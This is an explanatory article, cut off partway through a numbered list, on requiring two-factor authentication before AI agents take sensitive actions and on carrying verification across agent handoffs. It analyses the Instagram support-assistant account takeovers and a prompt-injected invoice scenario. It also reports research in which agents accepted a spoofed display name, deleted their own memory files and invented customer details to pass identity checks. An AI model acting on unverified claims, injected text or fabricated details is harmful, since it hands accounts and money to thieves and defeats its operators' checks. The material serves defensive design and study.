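# Two-Factor Authentication for Sensitive Actions by AI Agents, and How Verification Is Enforced at Handoffs

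## What do two-factor authentication and a handoff mean when an AI agent does the work?

Two-factor authentication (2FA) is proof of identity by two different kinds of evidence, usually a password plus something on a phone. Banks, email providers and employers ask for it because a thief who steals one still lacks the other. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the software that runs those calls. Companies now let agents reset passwords, change contact details and move money. Those jobs used to go through a web form or a human clerk, and the rules for when to ask for proof were built into the form or given to the clerk. Someone has to set those rules again for an agent. Many companies also split the work among several agents, so a customer starts with one and finishes with another. A handoff is the transfer of a conversation or task from one agent to another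 agent or to a person, and a check made before the handoff may or may not still count after it.

Suppose someone asks a bank's chat assistant to replace the phone number on an account and then, in the same chat, to send $4,000 to a new payee. Each request is ordinary by itself, but a thief could empty the account by making them in that order, because many banks text one-time codes to the phone number on file.

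### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. To do anything else, it has to write a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, which ordinary software then executes. For the bank's assistant, this might be `send_payment`, with a payee and the amount 4000. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, and the program runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. The model receives each tool's description and the results of its calls, but never the tool's code.

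Software can always refuse an action between the request and its execution. A gate is a check at that point that blocks a sensitive action until a stated condition is met. It can work without reading the chat, so that persuasive messages have no effect on it. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for making agents, includes a simple gate. A developer marks a tool such as `process_refund` as always needing approval, and the program then pauses and shows a person the tool's name and arguments before running it. Microsoft suggests this for refunds, purchases and irreversible actions.

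Who can refuse a tool call varies, though. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search and code execution, and the developer usually learns of those calls after they have happened. Other tools are very general, such as a command line or a web browser. If the bank's customer uses an agent with a browser, the tool call that sends the money may be a click on a button, and a gate that looks for the name `send_payment` will miss it. The bank's server can still refuse the payment when the click arrives, and it has to, because the agent's operator can no longer tell one click from another.

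### Identification, authentication and authorization

Identification is the claim about which person or account a request concerns. For example, an account number identifies an account but doesn't prove who typed it, since anyone who has received a cheque from that account has seen the number.

Authentication means showing possession and control of authenticators tied to an account, according to *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's requirements for federal online services. An authenticator is anything a person uses for this proof, such as a password or a security key. Authentication aims only to give reasonable assurance that the person using the service today is the one who used it before.

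Authorization is the decision to grant access. A bank may know who a customer is and still refuse to let them close someone else's account.

Identification, authentication and authorization are easy to confuse in a chat. A customer who writes that her name is Maria Ortiz, that she has lost her phone and that her account ends in 4471 has identified an account but has not proved that she is Maria. The language model receives the same text whether Maria or a thief wrote it. It is also a mistake to treat one login as authorization for everything that follows. Maria's password at the start of the chat is some evidence of who she is, but the bank still has to decide whether it is enough to allow a $4,000 transfer an hour later.

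### Why the factors have to be independent

A factor is one kind of evidence of identity: something the user knows (a password), has (a phone or security key) or is (a fingerprint or face). Temoshok and colleagues count authentication as multi-factor only if it combines different kinds of evidence, so a password plus a memorable word is still one factor. They also require a physical authenticator alongside any biometric match. One device can supply both factors, as when a phone releases its secret key only after reading a fingerprint.

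Two factors protect an account better than one only if stealing one does not also give the thief the other. Suppose attackers get the password for 1 account in 100 and the phone for 1 in 100. If the two thefts are unrelated, they have both for 1 account in 10,000. But if the bank lets anyone with the password change the phone number, an attacker who steals a password can also get the text-message codes, and 1 account in 100 is exposed again. Adding a third check by text message would not help, because that message would also go to the thief's number. This is why the first request in the bank chat is dangerous even though it moves no money.

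Agents add a new way for the two factors to lose their independence. An owner who gives a personal agent the bank password and lets it read text messages has given it both factors.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for "strong customer authentication", the EU's term for 2FA in payments. It requires that a breach of one factor not compromise the reliability of the others. When a customer uses a factor through a general-purpose device such as a phone, the payment provider must run the security software in separated environments and check that nobody has altered the device or the software.

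When the user is talking to an agent, there seems to be good reason to require two factors that differ in kind as well as being independent, because factors of one kind tend to fail in the same way. A person whom a fraudster has talked into typing one secret into a chat will probably type a second. *Independence of the elements for SCA*, a query submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, asks why independent factors must also differ in kind, and cites the EBA's June 2018 opinion that the two must come from different categories. The question was open again in 2025, when the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate legislation, asked in a discussion paper whether two biometric factors could count if they were independent. Perhaps they could, if separate systems read them.

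### Asking for more proof when the risk rises

If the bank's assistant demanded two factors before every answer, it would be impractical for small questions. Step-up authentication asks for additional or more recent proof of identity only when someone requests a riskier action. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way to do this on the internet.

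At the bank, it would work like this. Maria logs in with her password, and the assistant's software receives an access token, a piece of data that stands for her login. The software can use this token to fetch her balance. When it sends the same token with a payment request, the bank's payment server checks how and when she authenticated, finds this insufficient and refuses. The error message states the required kind of authentication, the maximum age of the login in seconds, or both. The software sends Maria to the bank's login service, where she proves her identity again, and the service issues a new token that records the method and time. The software then repeats the request with the new token.

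The server can decide how strong authentication must be based on its own assessment of risk. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop that requires stronger authentication when a purchase exceeds a threshold estimated by the shop's server. They also specify that renewing a token leaves the recorded login time unchanged, so when an agent keeps a session alive all day, renewal does not make the morning's login look recent.

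To use step-up, the bank has to decide which of its tools can take sensitive actions. A sensitive action is a tool call that changes who controls an account, moves money, or cannot easily be undone. Suppose the assistant has five tools.

| Tool call | What it does | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| `get_branch_hours` | Reads public information | No |
| `get_balance` | Reads private information | No, though it needs a login |
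| `update_phone_number` | Changes where the bank sends codes | Yes, it can change who controls the account |
| `add_payee` | Stores a new recipient | Depends on what the bank later allows for stored payees |
| `send_payment` | Moves money | Yes |

Adding a payee moves no money, and the customer can undo it. But adding one becomes a sensitive action if the bank skips checks on payments to stored payees. The European rules allow roughly that arrangement. A provider may waive strong authentication for payments to a customer's list of trusted payees, but must apply it whenever the customer creates or changes the list.

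Rules differ on whether showing a balance requires two factors. The same European rules let a provider show it without them, except on first access or when more than 180 days have passed since the customer last viewed it with strong authentication. US federal agencies must require two factors before they put any personal information online. Reading a balance cannot by itself make Maria lose her account, so it counts as harmless here. The balance is still private, though, and a thief could use it to sound convincing in the next chat.

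### What a handoff transfers

The bank might well divide these tools among three agents: a front-desk agent that answers questions, an accounts agent that can change the phone number, and a payments agent that can send money. Maria's chat would then pass through at least two handoffs.

In the common toolkits, a handoff is a tool call. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes how the model receives, alongside its other tools, one with a name like `transfer_to_refund_agent`, which it calls to pass the conversation to that agent. Software can therefore stop a handoff at the same point where it can stop a payment. In Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), the developer sets which handoffs are possible and the agents choose when to make them. If the developer declares no routes in the Python version of Microsoft's toolkit, every agent can hand off to every other by default, so the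 bank's front desk could pass a chat directly to payments.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a handoff, where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, from a similar-looking arrangement where the first agent stays in charge and calls the specialist as a tool for a limited job. Only a handoff changes which agent the customer is dealing with.

The conversation is the most obvious thing passed along in a handoff. OpenAI's toolkit gives the next agent the entire history unless the developer filters it. Microsoft's toolkit copies user and agent messages to all agents but leaves out tool calls and their results.

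A handoff also changes the available tools, because each agent has its own. A chat that could only look up branch hours before the handoff can now send $4,000, even though the user has given no new proof of identity.

Sometimes a handoff also passes on claims about the user. OpenAI's toolkit lets the model attach a short note with fields such as a reason or a summary, and nothing prevents the model from writing that the customer is verified. OpenAI tells developers to keep facts that their program already holds in a separate store. In Microsoft's arrangement, the next agent can receive such a claim without any note. If the accounts agent checks Maria's one-time code with a tool, the payments agent receives the message thanking her for verifying her identity but not the result of the check. Longer chains of handoffs can lose even more. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation*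 warns that details disappear when each agent passes on a summary of the previous summary.

### The stranger and the known owner

Two quite different situations call for proof before a sensitive action, and an attacker has different powers in each.

In the first setting, a company's agent is chatting with a stranger who claims to own an account, and the uncertainty is about who that person is. An attacker controls everything on the customer's side of the chat, may have bought the owner's personal details or password, and can start a new chat if the last one failed. The attacker does not control the company's software or, initially, the owner's phone. The Instagram account takeovers belong to this setting. Better instructions for the agent may help somewhat, but the attacker writes half of the conversation the agent relies on, so the company needs evidence from outside the chat.

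In the second case, a personal agent acts for an owner it already knows, perhaps with access to the owner's email and bank account. The uncertainty is about whether the owner wants a particular action, not who the owner is. An attacker doesn't control the owner's messages or devices, but can write something that the agent will read. Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an emailed invoice could contain a line telling the agent to change the phone number at the bank and pay 4,000 dollars to a new payee. If the model follows that instruction, both tool calls go out under the owner's genuine login. A stranger can also try prompt injection on a company's agent, for instance by pasting in a fake notice that the identity check has succeeded.

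This attack closely resembles cross-site request forgery, which has long been known in web security. Temoshok and colleagues describe a customer who has a bank session open, clicks a malicious link in an email, and unknowingly authorizes a large transfer. The login was real in that case too, so checking it more strictly would not have helped. The second setting can also go wrong without an attacker, because an agent can misread which of two payees its owner meant.

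It helps to require the owner to do something new at the moment of the action. Temoshok and colleagues describe one version of this, called authentication intent, in which the login process requires the person to do something, such as press a button, so that malware on the device cannot authenticate an attacker without the owner's knowledge. But this intent is only the intent to authenticate. A button press is evidence that someone was present, and whether that person knew about the 4,000 dollars depends on what the screen showed.

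The settings can also occur together in one chat, when a customer's personal agent talks to the bank's assistant. The bank then has to determine both who sent the agent and whether that person wants the transfer, and it may not be able to tell from the chat alone. A thief with a stolen password, an owner's agent following instructions hidden in a malicious invoice, and an owner with a new phone and a bill to pay can all produce the same two tool calls, with the same arguments, in the same order.

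## Why must identity be verified before an agent changes an account?

If an agent changes the email address or password on an account without verifying who is asking, it may hand the account to a thief. This happened on Instagram in the spring of 2026, when people took over other users' accounts by asking a support agent to help them log in. Instagram's owner, Meta, had to explain the failure in letters to US state attorneys general.

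### How the Instagram takeovers worked

In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admitted that support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced tests of an AI assistant that could help people recover accounts. The following March, Meta (2026) began rolling out the assistant globally, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish", with replies typically in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords, and Meta had also started offering it to people who could not log in, at first for select cases in the US and Canada.

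People who cannot log in are hard to help safely. They have lost a password, a phone or access to their email, which would normally help prove who they are, and a thief can claim the same loss.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the email address they gave did not match the one on the account, but a bug kept this check from working. When someone entered an address that had never been tied to the account, the system sent the link there anyway, and whoever opened it could set a new password.

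The attackers' own video shows the same failure. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, the attacker first used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the AI assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sent a one-time code there. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that the attacker then typed the code into the chat and a button for resetting the password appeared. The letter mentions a link where the video shows a code, perhaps because the tool had more than one route. In both accounts, the message went to an address the attacker had chosen.

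The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to April 17 and Meta's discovery of it to May 31, so the takeovers seem to have gone on for about six weeks. The notices list 20,225 people affected, or roughly 450 a day.

That total is an upper bound. Meta counted users without 2FA whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Some of them may have been owners using the tool as intended, to recover their own accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, therefore wrongly gave the total as a minimum, "at least 20,225". SecurityWeek, a trade publication, correctly noted that the true number could be smaller.

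Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the faulty code had produced. It put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint and told the users to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, so that the system compares the address with existing account information before any reset begins. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

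Some details remain disputed. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access on June 2, a day after a Meta spokesperson had said the problem was fixed. It also reports that members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some of those members were selling stolen accounts and so had a reason to make that claim, and some owners may only have noticed an earlier takeover on June 2. Meta confirms that the best-known victim, the Obama White House account, was hacked, but disputes that the hackers used this method.

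### What a one-time code proves

A person who types back a code has shown only that they can read messages sent to a certain address. To conclude that they own the account, the company must also know that the address belonged to the account's owner before the conversation began. It knows this if it sends the code to the address on file, but not if it sends the code to an address the requester has just supplied.

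Suppose 1,000 people ask for a password reset, and 100 of them are thieves. The company sends each person a code at the address on file. Perhaps 95% of the owners can still read mail there, while only 1% of the thieves have broken into the owner's mailbox. Then 855 owners and 1 thief pass. If each person may choose the address instead, all 1,000 pass, including the 100 thieves.

Sending a code to a new address still makes sense because it catches typing errors and confirms that the customer can receive mail there. But it is useful only once the customer has proved ownership of the account in some other way.

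If the company only ever writes to the address on file, it shuts out thieves but also the 45 owners who could not read the old mailbox, and they are the people who most need account recovery. The company needs other evidence to identify them. In December 2025, Meta listed the device a person usually uses, familiar locations and an optional selfie video. Location was poor evidence in this case because a VPN could fake it. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* reports that attackers succeeded even when they triggered Instagram's enhanced security.

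### Why 2FA kept the thieves out

Several early reports said that the attackers had defeated 2FA. The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) put "Bypassed 2FA" in its headline, and Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication.

According to Meta, a thief who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication (2FA). Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication, a broader term that includes 2FA. Their agreement with Meta is good evidence that 2FA stopped the attack, because people who advertise an exploit usually have reason to exaggerate its reach.

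The one-time code in the chat was part of the recovery process. The confusion probably comes from its resemblance to the codes people receive when they log in with 2FA. But a second factor is used in addition to a first, and the thieves had no password when they received this code. For an account without 2FA, the code was the only obstacle left.

According to the letter, the 2FA check came at login, after the password reset, so a thief could apparently change the password on a protected account but not log in. Meta's total excludes these cases, so it is an upper bound on accounts entered but not on accounts tampered with.

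2FA worked here because the faulty process gave away the password but did not change the second factor. This was partly luck, since Meta's *Customer support* page for the AI assistant lists setting up 2FA and changing contact information among the things it can do for users. If a stranger could have changed the second factor in the same unverified chat, 2FA would not have helped.

### Was the language model to blame?

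Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". This explanation has considerable merit, because a web form with the same bug and no language model would also have sent reset links to strangers, and the promised fix is an ordinary comparison of two addresses.

Still, Meta defines the tool in a way that rather favors the company. Meta says in the same letter that disabling the tool took the faulty code out of service, so the tool evidently depended on that code. An agent includes the software around the model, so the agent failed even if the model did what its developers wanted. Meta also does not explain what the model's job was. It may have instructed the model to check unfamiliar addresses, or only to pass along whatever the user typed.

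Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote the day before Meta's letter that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that many others "cannot be blocked as a class" because chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application". That seems to misdiagnose this incident. The missing check required no judgment, and a perfectly reliable model connected to the same software could have passed along the new address with the same result. A reader commented on Schneier's post that the reset function should send messages only to addresses already on file, which would have stopped the attack whatever anyone wrote in the chat. Schneier's warning applies much more strongly to a design in which the model itself decides who owns an account.

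The attackers' message was an ordinary request to a support tool built to act on such requests, so the model was not wrong to treat it as an instruction. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces one of the messages. In it, the attacker asks the assistant to link "my new email address", gives a username and promises to send the code. The message contains no hidden command and does not try to override the developer's rules. Many reports nevertheless called the attack prompt injection. The CyberSec Guru used the term in its headline, and Arthur, an AI company, cites Aiden Sinnott of the security firm Sophos for this view. Willison thought the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for letting a support bot skip the whole recovery process.

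Sinnott seems to use the term for any manipulation of a chatbot into harmful actions. That definition covers the takeovers, but it also covers every lie told to a chatbot. The label matters because it suggests filtering for injected instructions as the fix. Such a filter would probably have let this message through, since an honest customer with a new email address would write much the same thing.

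Malwarebytes prefers an older term from the 1980s, the confused deputy, which means a program that a user tricks into misusing powers the user lacks. The term fits the letter's description, since a stranger could not produce a reset link for someone else's account, but High Touch Support could have one sent. Malwarebytes adds that nobody had taught the chatbot how to verify owners. According to Meta, though, the check was missing from the code, so teaching the chatbot more would not have replaced it.

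As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor a regulator appears to have published a fuller explanation of the bug. The Maine and Nebraska records contain what Meta submitted, and its lawyer wrote the Nebraska letter, so only the company's own statements support the claim that the tool worked as intended. The evidence that the address check was missing is much stronger, because the videos show the result.

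### Agents that infer identity from the conversation

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what happens when a model does decide who someone is. The personal agents in the study had email accounts, file access and a private server on the chat platform Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to misuse them.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent detected that the permanent user ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

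In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly refused to believe this. But they checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account to ask whether it was genuine, and they treated the reply as proof, even though a thief in control of that account would have given the same answer.

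The researcher then offered other evidence, such as a photograph, and one agent replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The code that Instagram sent had the same flaw. But the agents were so strict that an owner who really had lost the accounts could not have convinced them.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often it happens. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also ran on models from early 2026, which developers have since improved on.

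### Human help desks make the same mistake

The Next Web says human support staff, unlike Meta's chatbot, would have verified the requester first. Some would have, but Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleges that the people on its help desk did not. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the suit Clorox filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran the desk.

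According to the complaint, someone phoned on August 11, 2023, posing as an employee, and asked for a new password for Okta, a login service. The support worker asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes the caller's reply in one transcript, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect." The worker reset both passwords, then reset the employee's MFA when the caller said it was not working. In later calls that day, the desk reset the MFA and the Okta login again and changed the phone number that received the employee's text-message codes.

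Clorox's 2FA didn't stop the attacker, because an unverified caller could get both factors replaced. The attacker used the first account to find an employee in IT security, then made the same kind of calls about that employee's account, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million.

These are allegations. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", said it had performed them reasonably, and called Clorox's internal security "inept". In the reply quoted by The Record, Cognizant does not say whether the worker checked who was calling.

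Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks AI agents are as inclined to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. But tricking an agent can take less work. The Clorox attacker had to keep up a story through several phone calls to get into two employees' accounts. On Instagram, an attacker could paste the same short message into a new chat for each target, at any hour, and get an answer within seconds.

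Clorox had a rule for verifying identity, whereas Instagram's check was broken. Since January 2023, Clorox had required help desk workers to send employees to a verification tool called MyID. If the tool was down, the worker had to ask for the employee's username and manager's name, which an outsider could perhaps have found out. After a reset, the worker was supposed to email the employee and the manager. Clorox says that it discussed such rules every week with the managers of the Cognizant team, and that in this case the worker asked no identity questions and sent no emails.

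## Do agents verify identity when their instructions tell them to?

Clorox alleges that its contractor's worker ignored the company's written rule about verifying callers. Companies give agents the same kind of rule, usually as a line in the model's instructions such as "verify the user before any change". Agents often follow it, but the instruction can't block a tool call if the model skips the check. In one experiment, a model regularly carried out the identity check using details it had made up.

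### How τ-bench tests a written rule

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent has a policy document in its instructions and tools that read and change the database of a shop or an airline. Another language model plays the customer from a short script. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required. The test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

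The shop's policy tells the agent to authenticate every customer at the start by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The agent must do this even if the customer has already given the ID. The airline's policy only tells the agent to obtain a user ID. Both rules only identify the customer, since anyone who has sent Maria a parcel knows her name and zip code.

The tools don't require the agent to look up the customer before acting. Yao and colleagues did write some restrictions into them, such as returning an error when a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. But the published code for exchanging goods checks only the order, the items and the payment method.

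A high score on τ-bench is weak evidence that an agent verifies identity, because an agent that skips the check can also get a full score. In the published examples, the simulated customer really is the account's owner, so the final database is the same whether or not the agent checks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after breaking the policy, for instance by returning goods without the customer's explicit consent. When they removed the policy document, GPT-4o, the best model they tested, still completed 56.8% of the shop tasks, compared with 61.2% with it.

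Their measure of consistency, the chance that an agent completes the same task in every one of several attempts, is more useful for security. GPT-4o completed about 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was below 25%. That model is long out of date, but an average success rate is still a poor guide to whether an agent will follow a safety rule, because a thief needs the agent to fail only once.

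### Stricter rules and newer scores

Sierra, the company behind the original test, added banking and voice versions in *τ³-Bench*. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking version, which has a stricter identity rule. The customer must correctly give two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. A name or user ID is not enough, and the agent must reveal nothing about the customer before verifying them. The agent must then call a tool that logs the verification.

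The example tasks list this call among the expected actions, so an agent that omits it should fail. This improves on the original test, but the model writes the log entry itself, so an agent that copied the details from the customer's profile and logged a check it never made could leave the same record as one that did the check. All four details are things a person knows, so together they count as one factor at most. A thief who has bought Maria's personal details would pass even if the agent followed the rule perfectly.

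When Shi and colleagues published the banking test, the best agent completed 25.5% of its 97 tasks. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Most of the difficulty comes from finding and applying rules scattered across about 700 documents, which is unrelated to identity. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures to agents taking the customer's word. In one task, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved all their disputes, and many agents apply the credits without checking.

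On the phone, the identity rule tends to fail in the opposite direction, by shutting out genuine customers. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks. The agents completed 31–51% of them with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise, interruptions and varied accents, while a text agent completed 85%. Authentication was the main obstacle in the failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them out, and then could not go on to the request. Accents alone lowered scores on the shop tasks by about 10 percentage points on average. Voice agents have improved quickly since, and the best score in Sierra's *τ-Voice* announcement is 67%, from April 2026.

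None of these scores isolates how often an agent breaks the identity rule.

### Adding a second model as a checker

One remedy is to have another model review each tool call before it runs. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this on the original τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model ran all 165 tasks three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 conversations.

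In the plain set-up, software runs whatever tool call the model writes. In the other two, the same model plays three roles: a planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a checker approves or rejects it. In one of these two set-ups, the checker's instructions also contain the company's policy rules. After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and tries again. If the checker rejects three attempts in a row, the software runs the last one anyway, so the checker cannot always block a call. This override happened in only 28 conversations.

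Sah and colleagues then searched the logs for policy breaches. They counted a completed task as safe only if the agent had verified the customer before changing anything, obtained explicit consent, and invented no details, such as a user ID. The table compares the plain setup with the one whose checker had the policy rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
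|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the checker stopped up to 94.1% of unsafe tool calls, with the highest rate in GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks. Yet almost none of the shop tasks that model completed were safe. A single breach makes a whole conversation unsafe, but this only partly explains the discrepancy. The audit found invented details in 93.7% of the model's shop conversations. If the checker had caught 94% of the invented details, it would have rejected about 16 for each one it missed, or roughly 10,000 in the shop tasks alone. Sah and colleagues count only about 2,400 runs of rejections in the entire experiment, nearly all of them a single rejection. So the 94.1% probably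 leaves out most of the invented details.

The rejections themselves seem to have caused few task failures. Sah and colleagues emphasize that the actor failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions, but these models failed most tasks anyway. In the set-ups with a checker, agents succeeded in 21.3% of conversations with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both. The increase in computation was clearer, since the extra roles and retries at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

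The checker lowered completion rates mainly in short conversations. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without a checker and 9.3% with one that knew the policy. By turn 15, the rates were nearly equal, at 22.7% and 22.0%. GLM-4-9B needed more turns, and its completion rate with the same kind of checker rose from 14.0% after ten turns to 25.3% after thirty. But extra turns did not make agents safer. In a separate run of the shop tasks, Sah and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 10 turns to as many as 80. Its completion rate stopped rising at 30 turns, and safe completions stayed near zero throughout.

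Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may do considerably better. The audit is also somewhat unreliable, because a script labelled the breaches and the model that cross-checked its labels, GPT-OSS-20B, was one of the two under test.

### Why the checker has to allow lookups

Under its instructions, the checker must reject tools that update the database, such as `cancel_pending_order`, until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. It must always approve tools that search for a customer, because the agent can confirm an identity only by looking up the email address or name that the customer gave.

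But the exception lets an agent search with invented details. In one shop conversation, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal information. GPT-OSS-20B, working without a checker, searched for a John Doe with zip code 12345, details the customer had never mentioned. Sah and colleagues report that the lookup worked and that the agent completed the task. This is puzzling because the name lists in Yao and colleagues' published code for generating customers include neither John nor Doe. Perhaps the lookup found nobody and the agent continued anyway. In either case, a checker that approves every search would have allowed this one.

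The same audit found no shop conversation in which GPT-OSS-20B changed data before the identity step. The model apparently followed the instruction to run a check first, but did not verify anyone's identity.

Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary software reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result, which would stop an agent from using a made-up order number. For the first lookup, the software would instead have to compare the details with what the customer typed. Neither check would stop a thief who types Maria's real email address, because the agent would not have made anything up.

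### Forcing a check before the action

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied agents that delegate work to other agents. Identity here means the label a subagent displays, such as its model name, not a customer's identity. In each of 1,890 tasks, one of four subagents had a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the agent in charge still acted on the advice in 72.0% of cases on average.

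Mao and colleagues then tested one model, MiniMax-M3, in three toolkits with instructions that required a check before any change. In OpenCode and Pi, this improved six of their eight measures of vulnerability. In OpenClaw, it improved only two and worsened the other six, probably because safer advice from the subagents seldom reached the agent in charge. The measure of harm at the end of the task hardly changed, falling from 17.6 to 17.3 in OpenCode and rising by one point in each of the others.

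The check finished in time in 91.1% of tasks in OpenCode, 88.8% in Pi and 75.6% in OpenClaw. Those figures are 5 to 9 points higher than without the requirement, but a gate would have made them 100%. A late check is much less useful. In tasks where the agent consulted all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread 13.4% of the time if the agent corrected course before its first action, and 56.5% if it did so later. The requirement also increased the average task time in OpenCode from 153 seconds to 341.

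Another intervention was attestation, which proves that a subagent's label is genuine. With it, the harm score rose in all three toolkits, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode but by only 0.2 in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation leaves the label visible and makes it more credible. The label shows which model a subagent runs on, but the agent in charge needed to know whether the subagent's advice was safe.

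### What a model can and cannot check

A checking model reads the same conversation as the agent, so the same text can mislead both. If a customer pastes in a fake notice that the identity check succeeded and the agent accepts it, the checker may well accept it too, especially if both are the same model. A checker that sees only the agent's summary may be even less reliable, because the summary may contain only the agent's claim that the customer is verified.

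Suppose an agent skips the identity check in 5 conversations out of 100. If the checker misses 6% of these lapses, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's, a skipped check goes uncaught in 3 conversations out of 1,000. If whatever misleads the agent always misleads the checker too, that rises to 50 in 1,000, the same as with no checker. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If the agent always complies and the checker misses 6% of unsafe actions at random, a thief who starts 12 new chats will probably get through at least once.

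Defenders of these checkers can reply that they catch breaches of policies that are hard to write as code. In an example from Sah and colleagues, an airline customer demanded a full refund, saying he had booked ten hours earlier. The agent was about to pay when the checker correctly rejected the refund, because the reservation was more than 24 hours old and was a basic economy ticket without insurance. Ordinary software could also have caught this by comparing the dates and looking up the ticket type.

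A second model seems worth having for rules that depend on what a message means. The airline's policy allows compensation only if the customer complains and explicitly asks for it, and the bank's policy forbids revealing anything about a customer before verification. Software cannot easily tell whether a sentence in a chat is a complaint or a leak, but a model usually can. The identity rule is much easier to write as code. Software can record that a customer has passed the check as soon as it happens, and look for that record before every update without reading the conversation.

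## How do handoff rules force verification to happen first?

If the identity check is only a written instruction, the model decides whether to run it. A company can take that decision away from the model by giving sensitive tools only to agents that an unverified user cannot reach at first, and by having software decide when the conversation may move to those agents. The software does this with handoff rules, which are conditions it evaluates to force or block a handoff. Each rule covers only certain routes between agents, so the sensitive tools still need their own check.

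### How the pattern works

The bank now adds an authentication agent alongside its front-desk, accounts and payments agents. The new agent has one tool that sends codes and another that checks them, and the front-desk agent has no sensitive tools. Suppose Maria has logged in with her password and asks the front-desk agent to send $4,000.

1. Software reads the verification status, which is the record of who has proved their identity, by what means, how strongly and when. It finds only a password login, which is not enough for a payment, and transfers the chat to the authentication agent.
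2. The authentication agent calls the code-sending tool. The tool looks up the phone number on file, texts a code there and returns only a message that it has done so. The model never receives the code.
3. Maria types the code into the chat, and the agent passes it to the code-checking tool. The bank's server compares the two codes and, if they match, updates the verification status.
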